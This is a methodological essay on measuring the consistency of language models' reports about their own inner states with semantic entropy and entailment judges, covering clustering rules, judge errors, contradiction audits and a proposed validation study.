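On factual questions, the method predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. Its average AUROC over five datasets was 0.79 for both Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The heat-kernel version beat semantic entropy in 72 percent of 60 combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was marginal for models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

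One of their examples shows why the graded score did better. Asked who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism in geology, Llama 2 kept naming James Hutton but added different details, such as his nationality, his profession or a year. Semantic entropy treated most of these answers as different, while the graded score took their similarity into account. Ou and colleagues also got their best results without clusters, so this study isn't the only evidence for grading.

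### Does grading solve the problem?

Grading helps when answers partly overlap, but it doesn't help the judge interpret a metaphor. Suppose each of the three answers about being pulled occurs three times in a sample of nine. Semantic entropy stays the same, and kernel language entropy with the same settings gives the following scores.

| Reading | Semantic entropy, strict rule | Kernel language entropy |
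|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| Figurative, image adds nothing | 0.637 | 1.255 |
| Figurative, a current is stronger | 1.099 | 1.412 |

The graded score separates the first and third readings, which semantic entropy could not do, but it still changes by more than 0.4 nats depending on how the judge reads the image. Under the second reading, semantic entropy is lower than under the literal reading because two of the answers now agree, while the graded score is higher because the third answer now contradicts them.

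The size of that rise depends on the values assigned to the labels. Nikitin and colleagues count a neutral pair as half as similar as an entailing one. This value worked well for predicting factual errors, but self-reports have no answer key, so nobody can check whether it is right for them. Researchers who use the method should at least show how the results change with other values.

The method also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge finds entailment in both directions between the two answers about a current because they share seven words, the method gives the pair the greatest possible weight. Nikitin and colleagues mention that DeBERTa's agreement with human raters averaged 0.80 in OATML's evaluation, compared with 0.87 between raters, and suggest that a stronger judge would improve their own scores.

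A researcher could also translate each metaphor into a literal claim before comparing answers, but the translation adds variation of its own. When Liu and colleagues had the largest GPT-3 model write four interpretations of each metaphor, the interpretations contradicted one another in 37.7 percent of cases. The three researchers who rated the interpretations agreed only moderately. A current model would surely do better, but the researcher would still have to check its translations.

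It seems safer to write a short list of literal claims in advance and ask the judge which of them each answer entails. For the image of a current, the list might include "the model favours one answer", "the model finds it hard to choose another" and "the model feels something". The judge then only has to go from metaphor to literal claim, which is the easier direction. Two answers with different images can match on the first claim but differ on the third. If the judge can't decide whether an answer entails the third claim, the researcher can record that claim as undecided.

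Liu and colleagues' paired design would make a good test of the judge. The judge should accept the first claim for "The pull towards that answer is as strong as a river in flood" and reject it for the same sentence with "a river in a drought". In their tests, GPT-3 Curie without training on the task got both members of a pair right only 17.4 percent of the time, mostly because it chose the more likely-sounding interpretation largely regardless of the metaphor.

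## First-person reports of experience: from adjectives to entailment

Chatbots usually deny having experiences when asked directly, but a fairly simple prompt can make them describe some. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was. GPT-4.1 described "a narrowing, a brightening", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported "an acute awareness of attention itself". Semantic entropy would sort such answers by meaning, but Berg and colleagues compared them with a yes-or-no classifier and with embeddings.

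### A judge with two labels

The first experiment included 50 runs of each model per condition at temperature 0.5. A language model then read each final answer, without the earlier conversation, and output 1 if the answer reported a subjective experience and 0 if the answer denied one or didn't report one. In three control conditions, the models either wrote about Roman history first, generated ideas about consciousness first, or went straight to the final question.

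After the self-referential prompt, five models reported an experience in all 50 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66 percent. In the controls, every model except Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in at most 2 percent of runs.

Treating the two labels as two clusters lets us convert these percentages to entropy. The entropy is 0.641 nats for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.168 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0 for the other five models. Splitting the labels into finer clusters could raise these values but not lower them. GPT-4o's 0, for example, could rise a good deal if a judge separated "concentrated presence" from "a loop where focus feeds back into itself".

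The two labels also don't cover uncertain answers. When Claude 4 Opus was asked the final question directly, the classifier counted all 50 answers as reports of experience. But the two sample answers that Berg and colleagues print for this condition are undecided. In one, the model writes that it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience" and that it is unclear whether its processing feels like anything. Either these excerpts omit a claim of experience or the classifier counted doubt as a claim. The entropy would be 0 whether the model consistently claimed experience or consistently expressed doubt.

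### Five adjectives from seven models

In their third experiment, Berg and colleagues used the same four conditions but asked each model to "describe any current state" in exactly five adjectives. They planned 20 lists per model and condition, converted each list into an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within a condition. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

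The table gives their averages. The last two columns are a separate count, based on the seven sample lists they print for each condition, one per model.

| Condition | Mean cosine similarity | Adjectives shared by two sample lists, on average | Pairs of sample lists sharing at least three, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 0.657 | 1.52 | 2 |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 1.76 | 8 |
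| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 1.43 | 1 |
| No earlier task | 0.603 | 1.76 | 1 |

Berg and colleagues argue that independently trained models should describe an unusual state in different ways, so the higher similarity after the self-referential prompt suggests that they settle into a common state. The difference from the history task is only 0.029, though, and the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ overstates the evidence for it. That p-value treats 9,591 pairs as independent, but they come from only 139 lists, each of which occurs in 138 pairs. About one pair in seven compares two lists from the same model, so the similarity score doesn't purely measure agreement between models. The pair counts for the last two conditions imply 147 and 160 lists, more than the 140 that seven models with 20 lists each would produce, and Berg and colleagues don't explain the difference.

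Some of the shared vocabulary came from the prompt, which mentions a self-referential loop, focus, the present state and remaining disciplined. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sample list is focused, present, recursive, self-referential and disciplined, so only "recursive" is new. Across the seven sample lists, 14 of the 35 adjectives repeat a word from the prompt or a form of it. For the history task the count is 17, with words such as "informative" and "historical". These two conditions also have the highest cosine similarity. The history task partly controls for echoing the prompt, but it doesn't show how similar the self-referential lists would be without the echo.

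### What similar embeddings show

High cosine similarity shows that the models used related vocabulary, but not that their lists describe the same state or are even compatible. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas entailment often isn't. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) note in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* that symmetric measures therefore can't capture one-way relations such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

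In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, clusters of short factual answers based on embeddings agreed with a human rater about as well as clusters based on entailment. Embeddings seem to work less well on self-reports. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes (2026) collected answers about identity, consciousness, memory and similar topics from five open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and had ten people rate the consistency of 80 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity was only weakly related to the ratings, while the labels of a RoBERTa classifier trained on NLI data tracked them much more closely. An earlier version of the paper also found that, on abstract themes, answers with stable embeddings often contradicted one another.

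### Turning the lists into clusters

A researcher would have to turn each list of adjectives into a sentence before applying entailment clustering. The obvious template, "I am focused, present, recursive, self-referential and disciplined", assumes that the adjectives describe the model, but the prompt asked for "any current state" without specifying whose. After the history task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adjectives included "informative" and "historical", which fit the text it had been writing. The template would turn the second into "I am historical", a claim the model didn't make.

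A sentence with five adjectives entails another only if it entails all five of the other's adjectives. After the self-referential prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list was attentive, introspective, concentrated, self-aware and disciplined, and GPT-4o's was attentive, concentrated, present, disciplined and reflective. The lists share three words, and "introspective" and "reflective" nearly match, but nothing in Claude's list entails "present", and GPT-4o's list doesn't clearly entail "self-aware". The pair is neutral in both directions, so both the strict and relaxed rules separate the lists. Under either rule, 20 lists from one model could easily form 20 clusters and have an entropy of 2.996 nats, even if most of the adjectives recur.

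One could instead count two lists as the same if they share at least three of their five adjectives. But semantic entropy needs a transitive relation, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, and this one isn't transitive. In the sample lists from the history task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list shares three adjectives with GPT-4.1's and three with Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but the GPT-4.1 and Gemini lists share only two with each other.

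With OATML's first-member comparison, the score then depends on the order. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list comes first, four others join it, leaving clusters of five, one and one and an entropy of 0.796. If the two Gemini lists come first, the clusters have two, two, two and one members, and the entropy is 1.352. The seven self-referential lists score 1.550 in any order. By this rule they are more varied than the history lists, although the embeddings made them more alike. (The rule is partly to blame, since it counts "recursive" and "looping" as different.)

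It seems better to leave the lists whole and have the judge decide which single adjectives mean the same thing. A researcher can then report how many lists include each meaning. If "attentive", "concentrated" and "focused" count as one meaning, six of the seven self-referential lists include it, and six include "present". "Analytical" appears in all seven lists that the models wrote without an earlier task.

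These counts pool seven models, which is fine for asking whether different models agree. Semantic entropy measures how much one model's answers to one question vary in meaning, so it should be calculated separately from each model's 20 lists. With pooled lists, seven models that each repeated a different list would score 1.946 nats, although no model's answers varied.

### Seven clusters of explanations

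Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, clustered free text that models wrote about themselves. They had 22 models complete 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and explain their answers, then computed embeddings of the 1,976 explanations, reduced them to fewer dimensions, and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points. This produced seven clusters with an average cohesion of 0.91, and an expert with a background in psychology read them for recurring themes. In one cluster, the models refer to their training data and lack of personal experience, and in another, they refer to avoiding contradictions in their answers.

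These clusters group explanations by topic, so they are much broader than meaning clusters. Fedorinina and colleagues set the minimum size at 150 explanations, so a rare claim couldn't have its own cluster, however clearly a model stated it. An explanation in which a model claims some personal experience could be in the same cluster as one in which a model denies having any, because both discuss personal experience. The high cohesion doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that the texts in a cluster have similar embeddings.

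Before clustering, they also removed stock phrases such as references to the limitations of language models. That makes sense for studying how models justify their test answers, but in a study of self-reports it could delete a whole answer, such as "as a language model, I have no feelings."

### "I notice" and "it seems to me"

Full sentences give an entailment judge more information than adjectives do, but what a first-person sentence entails often depends on a verb that is easy to overlook. In another of Berg and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to find a married bachelor and wrote, "I notice tension arising from the impossible task." This is true only if the tension exists, because one can't notice something that isn't there, whereas "It seems to me that there is tension" could be true without any tension.

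Linguists say that "notice that" presupposes what follows it, meaning that the speaker takes it for granted. A presupposition normally survives negation, which makes some denials misleading:

| Answer | Does it entail "I am uneasy"? | Does "I am uneasy" entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| I notice that I am uneasy | yes | no |
| I don't notice that I am uneasy | usually, since it presupposes the unease | no |
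| I notice no unease | no | no |
| It seems to me that I am uneasy | no | no, on the ordinary reading |

The second answer, unlike the third, assumes that the unease exists, although the two look like paraphrases. A model is more likely to write the third, which leaves open whether there is unease that it fails to notice. A judge could therefore label "I notice no unease" and "I am uneasy" as neutral, although many readers would consider them contradictory.

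Suppose nine answers consist of three each of "I am uneasy", "I notice that I am uneasy" and "It seems to me that I am uneasy". The strict rule gives three clusters and an entropy of 1.099. The relaxed rule merges the first two, which lowers the entropy to 0.637, as long as the judge labels the third neutral towards both. If the judge ignores the verbs, it treats all nine answers as "I am uneasy", which gives one cluster and an entropy of 0.

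A researcher can check a judge for this with a few dozen pairs that differ only in the verb and the negation. If the judge accepts that "it seems to me that I am uneasy" entails "I am uneasy" as readily as it does for "I notice that I am uneasy", it is ignoring the verb. "It seems to me" can also be a hedge, like "probably", and then it should be treated as a marker of how strong the claim is.

Feelings complicate the table further because some philosophers deny that anyone can seem to themselves to be in pain without being in pain, even though a straight stick can seem bent in water. If unease is like pain in this way, "It seems to me that I am uneasy" does entail "I am uneasy", at least when both sentences are about how things feel.

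Many of the answers Berg and colleagues collected don't use the first person. The researchers asked about "the" direct subjective experience without saying whose, so GPT-4.1 could reply that "focus is aware of itself focusing". In a control condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed the experience "primarily on your end", meaning the user's. A judge can't tell whether two such answers conflict without first determining whose experience each is about.

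### Curious in what sense?

A language model's report "I am curious" can mean that the model is in a state that makes it ask questions and explore a topic, or that it feels something. The online essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* similarly distinguishes "functional feelings", internal states with roles similar to those of human feelings, from phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the system. The essay leans towards the view that language models have functional feelings and leaves open whether they are phenomenally conscious.

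Gemini wrote that it had started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants. Comșa and Shanahan consider a functional reading, in which the phrase could refer to activity in the part of the network that represents elephants. They call this reading highly charitable and don't accept the report as introspection. But their definition of introspection doesn't require consciousness, so a model could in principle report a functional state correctly without feeling anything.

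The adjective lists suggest that models use the same word whether they deny or claim experience. In the first experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet denied any experience in all 50 runs without an earlier task, yet its sample list for that condition includes "attentive". So does its list after the self-referential prompt, where it claimed experience every time. The word is presumably functional in the first list and may be meant to describe an experience in the second. A bare list gives an embedding model little information to distinguish the two uses.

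For an entailment judge, the sense can change the label:

| Pair of answers | Functional reading of "curious" | Felt reading of "curious" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am curious" and "I have no feelings" | neutral | contradiction |
| "I am curious" and "I feel curious" | neutral, if only the second implies a feeling | each entails the other |

Two careful people could therefore label the same pair differently and both be right. In the first row, the choice of label doesn't affect semantic entropy, because both rules separate neutral pairs as well as contradictory ones. If a model gives each answer five times, the score is 0.693. But on the felt reading five of the ten answers must be false, while on the functional reading all ten could be true. In the second row, the choice changes the score from 0.693 to 0.

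### How far people agree

The ten people in Prestes's study rated consistency on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.553 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They found the task fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.6 out of 5, so confusion about what to do probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.564, and that of the average over all ten was 0.928. By the standard formula, three raters would reach about 0.80 and five about 0.87. This is encouraging for testing a judge against human labels, but the formula assumes that raters differ through random error. If half the raters read "curious" functionally and half read it as a feeling, the average matches neither group's ratings.

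Prestes's raters didn't choose among the three NLI labels, so we can't tell from the study how much of their disagreement concerned "neutral". People often disagreed even about the ordinary sentences in Williams and colleagues' collection, and nothing suggests that self-reports would be easier to label. A researcher could ask each person to label a pair twice, once on each reading. Any remaining disagreement would then be about something else, such as how much a hedge weakens a claim.

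Semantic entropy might help describe such disagreement. Torres-Moreno and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Staliūnaitė and Vlachos to use it for ambiguity and varying labels in NLI. A simpler option is to compute a model's score separately from each person's labels and publish the range. For "I am curious" and "I feel curious", reporting a range from 0 to 0.693 would be more honest than reporting only the one score chosen by majority vote.

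### The missing study

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that applies semantic entropy to language models' reports about their inner states, but two studies come close. In the main part of one, Prestes collected ten answers from each model to each of 21 prompts and used a classifier to label pairs of answers, but the study's four measures of consistency don't include the entropy of meaning clusters. In the other, Balani and Panda had a language model label each answer about experience or philosophy as affirming, denying, uncertain or conditional before they computed embeddings. The counts of these labels would give a simple entropy of verdicts, which their paper doesn't report.

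The smallest useful study would test whether an entailment judge groups self-reports as people do. It could be quite small:

1. Ask one model four questions about its states and four factual questions, ten times each, in fresh conversations and with no prompt to attend to itself. This gives 80 answers and 360 pairs of answers to the same question.
2. Have three people independently label each pair as the same in meaning, different but compatible, or contradictory. They label the 180 pairs of self-reports twice, once on the functional and once on the felt reading. At 20 seconds per label, this takes each person three hours.
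3. Have the entailment judge sort the same answers by the strict rule, and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
4. Compare the judge's scores with the scores from each person's groups, separately for the two kinds of question.

The judge passes if its scores differ from people's scores no more than those differ from one another. If people agree on the factual answers but not on the self-reports, a better judge won't help, and the instructions need to define sameness more narrowly. *Calibrated?* did this for medicine by telling its clustering model to group answers with the same diagnosis, treatment or class of drug. For self-reports, the instructions might group answers that give the same verdict on the same state, under the same reading.

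The choice of model and questions matters too. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) found that Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters consistently deny being sentient. Ten near-identical denials would be an easy test for any judge, so the researcher should first check that the answers vary. The researcher should also keep the wording fixed, because the small model that Šekrst tested described itself in three incompatible ways depending on how she framed the question. A score computed within one framing would not reflect those differences.

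Passing this test would show that the score measures differences in meaning, but a high score would still need interpretation. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies the diversity of models' opinions, treats high semantic entropy on open-ended questions as a sign of several reasonable viewpoints rather than uncertainty. The researcher could use the labels from step 2 to check which applies to self-reports, by seeing whether the differing answers are mostly compatible or contradictory.

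## Contradictory answers in the same cluster

If an entailment judge puts "yes" and "no" in one cluster, a model that contradicts itself looks consistent. For self-reports, this is probably a worse error than separating answers that mean the same thing, because a researcher who finds high entropy will usually read the answers to see how they differ, while an entropy of 0 gives little reason to look. Few researchers have checked how often judges make this error, and the most useful check so far used trivia questions.

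### An audit of 200 merged pairs

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compares semantic entropy with other ways of deciding when a program can act on a model's answer without human review. In the main tests, two short answers count as the same only if they match exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Chejarla then repeated the tests on TriviaQA and NQ-Open with an entailment judge and the strict rule. Eight open models answered 1,000 questions from each dataset. The judge was DeBERTa-v3-small, because the larger model that Kuhn and colleagues used was too slow for 297,463 pairs of answers.

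The judge merged 9,812 pairs. Chejarla took a random sample of 200 merges, and one person labelled 175 acceptable (such as "yale" with "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 joined two different names, such as "bagpuss" with "casper" or "kiwano" with "kiwi".

The share of clearly wrong merges is 16 in 200, or 8 percent. Wilson's formula, which works well for small shares, gives the sampling interval:

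(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval runs from 5.0 to 12.6 percent. If the debatable merges also count as wrong, the share is 12.5 percent and the interval runs from about 9 to 18 percent. Neither interval accounts for the rater's mistakes, which can't be estimated with only one rater.

Switching from exact matching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every method that compares answers, by 0.011 to 0.026. For semantic entropy with five samples, it fell from 0.824 to 0.808. The wrong merges may be responsible, but Chejarla didn't test this. Correct merges could also have lowered the AUROC, if models vary their wording more when they are unsure of the answer. The result depends on a small judge and very short answers, and Chejarla expects a larger judge to avoid most of the wrong merges.

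A judge can wrongly merge answers that don't contradict each other. If a trivia question has one right answer, "bagpuss" and "casper" can't both be right, so merging them puts a contradiction in the cluster. But "I notice some curiosity" and "I notice a pull towards finishing" can both be true, even though they differ in meaning. Merging them is wrong and makes the entropy too low, but the model hasn't contradicted itself. An audit of self-reports therefore needs to count wrong merges and contradictions separately.

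The audit also covered only pairs that the judge had labelled equivalent. Two answers can be in the same cluster without the judge having compared them, so the share of wrong pairs within clusters could be higher than 8 percent.

### How much entropy a merged contradiction removes

Merging five claims to have preferences with five denials lowers the score from 0.693 to 0, the worst case for ten answers. The within-cluster contradiction rate, the share of answer pairs in the same cluster that contradict each other, reveals this error. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and 25 of them pair a claim with a denial, so the rate is 56 percent.

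The table shows the rate for other splits when a judge puts all ten answers in one cluster. The last column gives the score a correct judge would have produced.

| Claims and denials in the cluster | Contradictory pairs | Within-cluster contradiction rate | Correct entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 of 45 | 20% | 0.325 |
| 8 and 2 | 16 of 45 | 36% | 0.500 |
| 7 and 3 | 21 of 45 | 47% | 0.611 |
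| 6 and 4 | 24 of 45 | 53% | 0.673 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 of 45 | 56% | 0.693 |

In a cluster of ten answers, a single misplaced answer that contradicts the other nine makes 20 percent of the pairs contradictory, even though only a tenth of the answers are misplaced.

The rate also depends on which pairs a researcher counts. If a model repeats one sentence word for word seven times, those answers form 21 pairs that can't contradict each other, and including them lowers the rate. Large clusters also contribute far more pairs to the total, since a cluster of ten has 45 pairs and a cluster of three has 3. It helps to report the rate for each question, with and without identical answers. If a judge puts every answer in its own cluster, there are no pairs to check, so a low rate is a good sign only if the clusters are reasonable.

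### Opposites that share most of their words

A contradiction enters a cluster most directly when the judge labels two opposite answers as entailing each other. Early NLI models often did this. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) took sentences from the collection by Williams and colleagues and replaced one word with its antonym, producing pairs like "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is nearly always "contradiction". When three people checked 100 of the pairs, at least two agreed with that label for 86 of them.

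The six models scored between 63 and 74 percent on ordinary pairs from the same collection. On the antonym pairs, where guessing would give 33 percent, the best model scored only 36.4 percent and the others scored between 6 and 15 percent. About 87 percent of the errors were false entailments, which Naik and colleagues attribute to word overlap, since the two sentences in a pair differ in a single word.

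Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right, 90 percent had appeared in contradictory sentences in the training data, compared with 57 percent of the pairs that both got wrong. This could matter for self-reports, because pairs like "engaged" and "detached" are probably rarer in captions and news text than "hot" and "cold".

These models predate DeBERTa, so their scores are only of historical interest. Later classifiers did much better on the opposites in Chakrabarty and colleagues' metaphor pairs, though RoBERTa still accepted most of the false conclusions from idioms in Stowe and colleagues' dataset. No one appears to have tested the current judges on first-person antonym pairs such as "I like being interrupted" and "I dislike being interrupted".

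The strict rule offers some protection, because the judge has to make the mistake in both directions to merge two opposites. If it wrongly accepts one opposite in ten in each direction, and the errors are independent, it merges one pair in a hundred. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Two sentences share the same words whichever comes first, so a judge misled by word overlap in one direction will probably make the same mistake in the other. If the errors always occur together, it merges one pair in ten.

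Adding the question to each answer can make the overlap worse. "Yes, I do" and "No, I don't" have little in common, but most of the words are the same once "Do you have preferences of your own?" comes before each. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compares clusters with and without the question for models that answer questions about medical images. Including the question helped when the answers were bare labels such as "yes", but it tended to hurt with longer answers, especially with embeddings. The paper attributes this to the long shared beginning. For self-reports, this is another reason to rewrite a bare "yes" as a full sentence instead of adding the question.

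### Comparing only with the first member

Contradictory answers can also share a cluster because the judge never compares them. In the usual procedure, a new answer only has to match the first member of a cluster. Consider three answers to a question about preferences:

- A: "I have preferences in a functional sense, but not real felt ones."
- B: "I do have preferences."
- C: "I don't have real preferences."

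A judge could reasonably find that A entails B, since functional preferences are preferences, and that A entails C, since in A the model denies having real ones. It could also label B and C contradictory, because B looks like a yes and C like a no. Under the relaxed rule, A can then share a cluster with B or with C, but B and C shouldn't share one with each other.

If A comes first, B and C both join it. The procedure never compares B with C, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. If B comes first, A joins B, but C contradicts B and starts a second cluster, which gives an entropy of 0.637. Starting with C also gives 0.637. Two of the six possible orders begin with A, so the same three answers score 0 a third of the time.

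The effect doesn't go away with more answers. Suppose a sample consists of four A answers, three B answers and three C answers:

| First answer | Chance in a random order | Clusters | Entropy in nats | Within-cluster contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 0 | 20% (9 of 45 pairs) |
| B or C | 60% | 7 and 3 | 0.611 | 0% (0 of 24 pairs) |

A researcher who saw only the entropy would call the model perfectly consistent in the first case and quite inconsistent in the second. The contradiction rate shows a problem in the first case.

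The judge's three labels can't all be logically correct. If A is true and entails both B and C, then B and C are both true, so they don't contradict each other. The labels conflict because they depend on a functional sense of "preferences" when the judge compares A with B, but on felt preferences when it compares B with C. A typical reader might well switch between these senses too.

Even a perfect judge could put contradictory answers in the same cluster. A flat denial of feelings and a "yes" can both join "I don't have feelings the way you do", because each is compatible with it. In a similar example from Chejarla, the year 2000 is compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but those dates are not compatible with each other, so the clusters can depend on the order of the samples.

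With the strict rule and a perfect judge, the order of the answers doesn't affect the result. No two of A, B and C entail each other in both directions, so the answers always form clusters of four, three and three, with an entropy of 1.089. Kuhn and colleagues concede that with a real judge, the result may depend on the order.

### Chains of small steps

Some researchers avoid the dependence on order by linking every pair of answers that the judge considers equivalent and treating everything connected by links as one cluster. Obeso and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Gautam and colleagues did it with a DeBERTa model. The order of the answers no longer affects the clusters, but two answers can now share a cluster through a chain of others, even if the judge would call them contradictory. Take four reports about long arithmetic:

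1. "I enjoy long arithmetic."
2. "I quite like long arithmetic."
3. "I don't mind long arithmetic."
4. "Long arithmetic does nothing for me."

A lenient judge might accept each answer as equivalent to the next, especially since people use "I don't mind" for both mild liking and indifference. These links would put all four answers in one cluster, giving an entropy of 0. But the fourth answer contradicts the first and second, so two of the six pairs in the cluster are contradictions.

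Chains become more likely as the sample grows, since each new answer can connect answers that were previously unconnected. A researcher who draws 100 answers to catch rare reports could therefore end up with fewer clusters than one who draws ten. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, similarity also spreads through intermediate answers but weakens along the way, whereas the two ends of a chain count as fully equivalent.

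*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures how diverse the claims in models' texts are, also adds a claim to a cluster if the claim and at least one member entail each other. It then breaks up large clusters with DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN. A language model rated the resulting clusters at 4.17 out of 5 on average and estimated that they missed about 14 percent of the unclustered claims that belonged in them. The average rating is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many clusters contain opposite claims.

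### Rules that keep contradictions out

One remedy is to require each new answer to match every member of a cluster before joining it, which takes little compute for ten answers. Another is a contradiction filter, which blocks any merge that would put contradictory answers in the same cluster. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the four reports about arithmetic.

| Condition for sharing a cluster | Cluster sizes | Entropy in nats | Contradictory pairs inside clusters |
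|---|---|---|---|
| Match the first member | 2 and 2, or 3 and 1 | 0.693 or 0.562 | 0, or 1 if "I don't mind" comes first |
| Any chain of links | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Any chain of links, with a filter | 2 and 2, or 3 and 1 | 0.693 or 0.562 | 0 |
| Match every member | 2 and 2, or 2, 1 and 1 | 0.693 or 1.040 | 0 |

Both remedies remove the contradictions, but they make the clusters depend on order again. Under the last rule, if "I quite like" and "I don't mind" are grouped early, neither of the other answers matches both, so each of those forms its own cluster.

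Requiring an answer to match every member of a cluster also causes more wrong splits, because one missed entailment keeps the answer out. If a judge recognises 95 percent of truly equivalent pairs and its errors are independent, an answer that belongs in a cluster of nine joins it with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) groups Turkish synonyms by adding a word to a cluster only if it is linked to a large enough share of the members. This prevents weak chains without requiring a link to every member. The procedure also starts with the highest-confidence pairs, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. Both ideas would carry over to self-reports. A threshold of two thirds, for example, would still keep "Long arithmetic does nothing for me" out of a cluster with the first three answers, because it is linked to only one of them.

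To break a chain of linked answers, a contradiction filter has to check the pairs that share a cluster without a direct link. Checking only the pairs that the judge has already linked does very little, because a judge that outputs one label per direction and chose "entailment" both times did not choose "contradiction" for that pair. Gautam and colleagues include a filter to keep antonyms apart, but they evaluate their whole procedure by how well it detects false answers, which doesn't show how many antonyms the filter catches.

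Even then, a filter can't catch a contradiction that the judge mislabels. If the judge labels "I like being interrupted" and "I dislike being interrupted" as entailing each other, the filter will have no contradiction to block. The filter should use a second judge, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

### How the judges compare with people

Researchers have compared judges with people more often than they have compared the rules for joining a cluster. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tested several methods on 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Questions about inner states can also have more than one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each of the 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

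The table gives the share of answer pairs on which a method agreed with the person about whether the two answers belong together.

| Method | Questions where the person found several meanings | Questions where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier, strict rule | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini as the judge, strict rule | 84% | 80% |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 82% | 79% |
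| Embeddings with HDBSCAN | 69% | 60% |

In the last column, every disagreement is a wrong split, because the person put all the answers together. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20 percent of these pairs and the classifier 11 percent, so a language model isn't automatically the better judge. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, though, and a current one might do better. The middle column doesn't separate wrong splits from wrong merges.

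Pair agreement can therefore be the same for two opposite errors. If ten answers share one meaning and a judge separates one of them, 9 of the 45 pairs are wrong. If nine answers agree, one contradicts them and the judge merges all ten, 9 pairs are also wrong, so agreement is 80 percent in both cases. The first error raises the entropy from 0 to 0.325, and the second lowers it from 0.325 to 0. A study that validates a judge for self-reports should report the two errors separately.

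AUROC also can't show whether entailment or embeddings cluster answers better. Gautam and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better, although entailment usually did better when models had to answer in one sentence. They also chose the similarity threshold for embeddings that detected the most false answers, which isn't possible for reports about feelings because nobody knows which of those are false.

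The most relevant evidence for self-reports is Prestes's finding that a classifier's labels tracked people's consistency ratings much better than embeddings did, which favours entailment. No one seems to have tested filters or all-pairs matching against clusters that people made. Until someone does, the strict rule with a threshold on the share of matching members seems a sensible default, with a second judge to look for contradictions.

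### An audit for self-reports

A researcher can check the clusters of self-reports without knowing whether any report is true, because the check concerns only whether answers conflict. It has five steps:

1. Have the first judge label every pair of answers to the same question in both directions, and save the labels. Ten answers require 90 labels.
2. Form the clusters and compute the entropy.
3. Have a second judge label every pair inside a cluster as equivalent, compatible or contradictory.
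4. Have at least two people label a random sample of the pairs that the second judge called contradictory and a random sample of the rest, without seeing its labels.
5. Shuffle the answers 100 times, form the clusters again from the saved labels, and report the range of scores.

The second judge should come from a different model family. Chejarla measured how often a second answer repeats a wrong first answer. Depending on the dataset, a new sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer in 41 to 77 percent of cases, while a similarly sized model from another family did so in 19 to 44 percent. The study used test questions rather than entailment labels, but two judges from one family could easily share mistakes about antonyms too.

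People have to check some of the pairs that the second judge didn't flag, because it also misses contradictions. Suppose the clusters contain 400 pairs and the second judge flags 40 as contradictory. People agree with 30 of those. They also find 3 contradictions in a sample of 120 of the other 360 pairs, which suggests about 9 in all 360. The estimated rate is then 39 in 400, or about 10 percent. Checking only the flagged pairs would have given 7.5 percent.

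If people find no contradictions in 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent, but if they check only 50 pairs, it could be as high as 6 percent. Pairs from the same cluster aren't independent, because one misplaced answer creates several contradictory pairs. It is therefore better to draw a few pairs from each of many clusters than many pairs from a few clusters.

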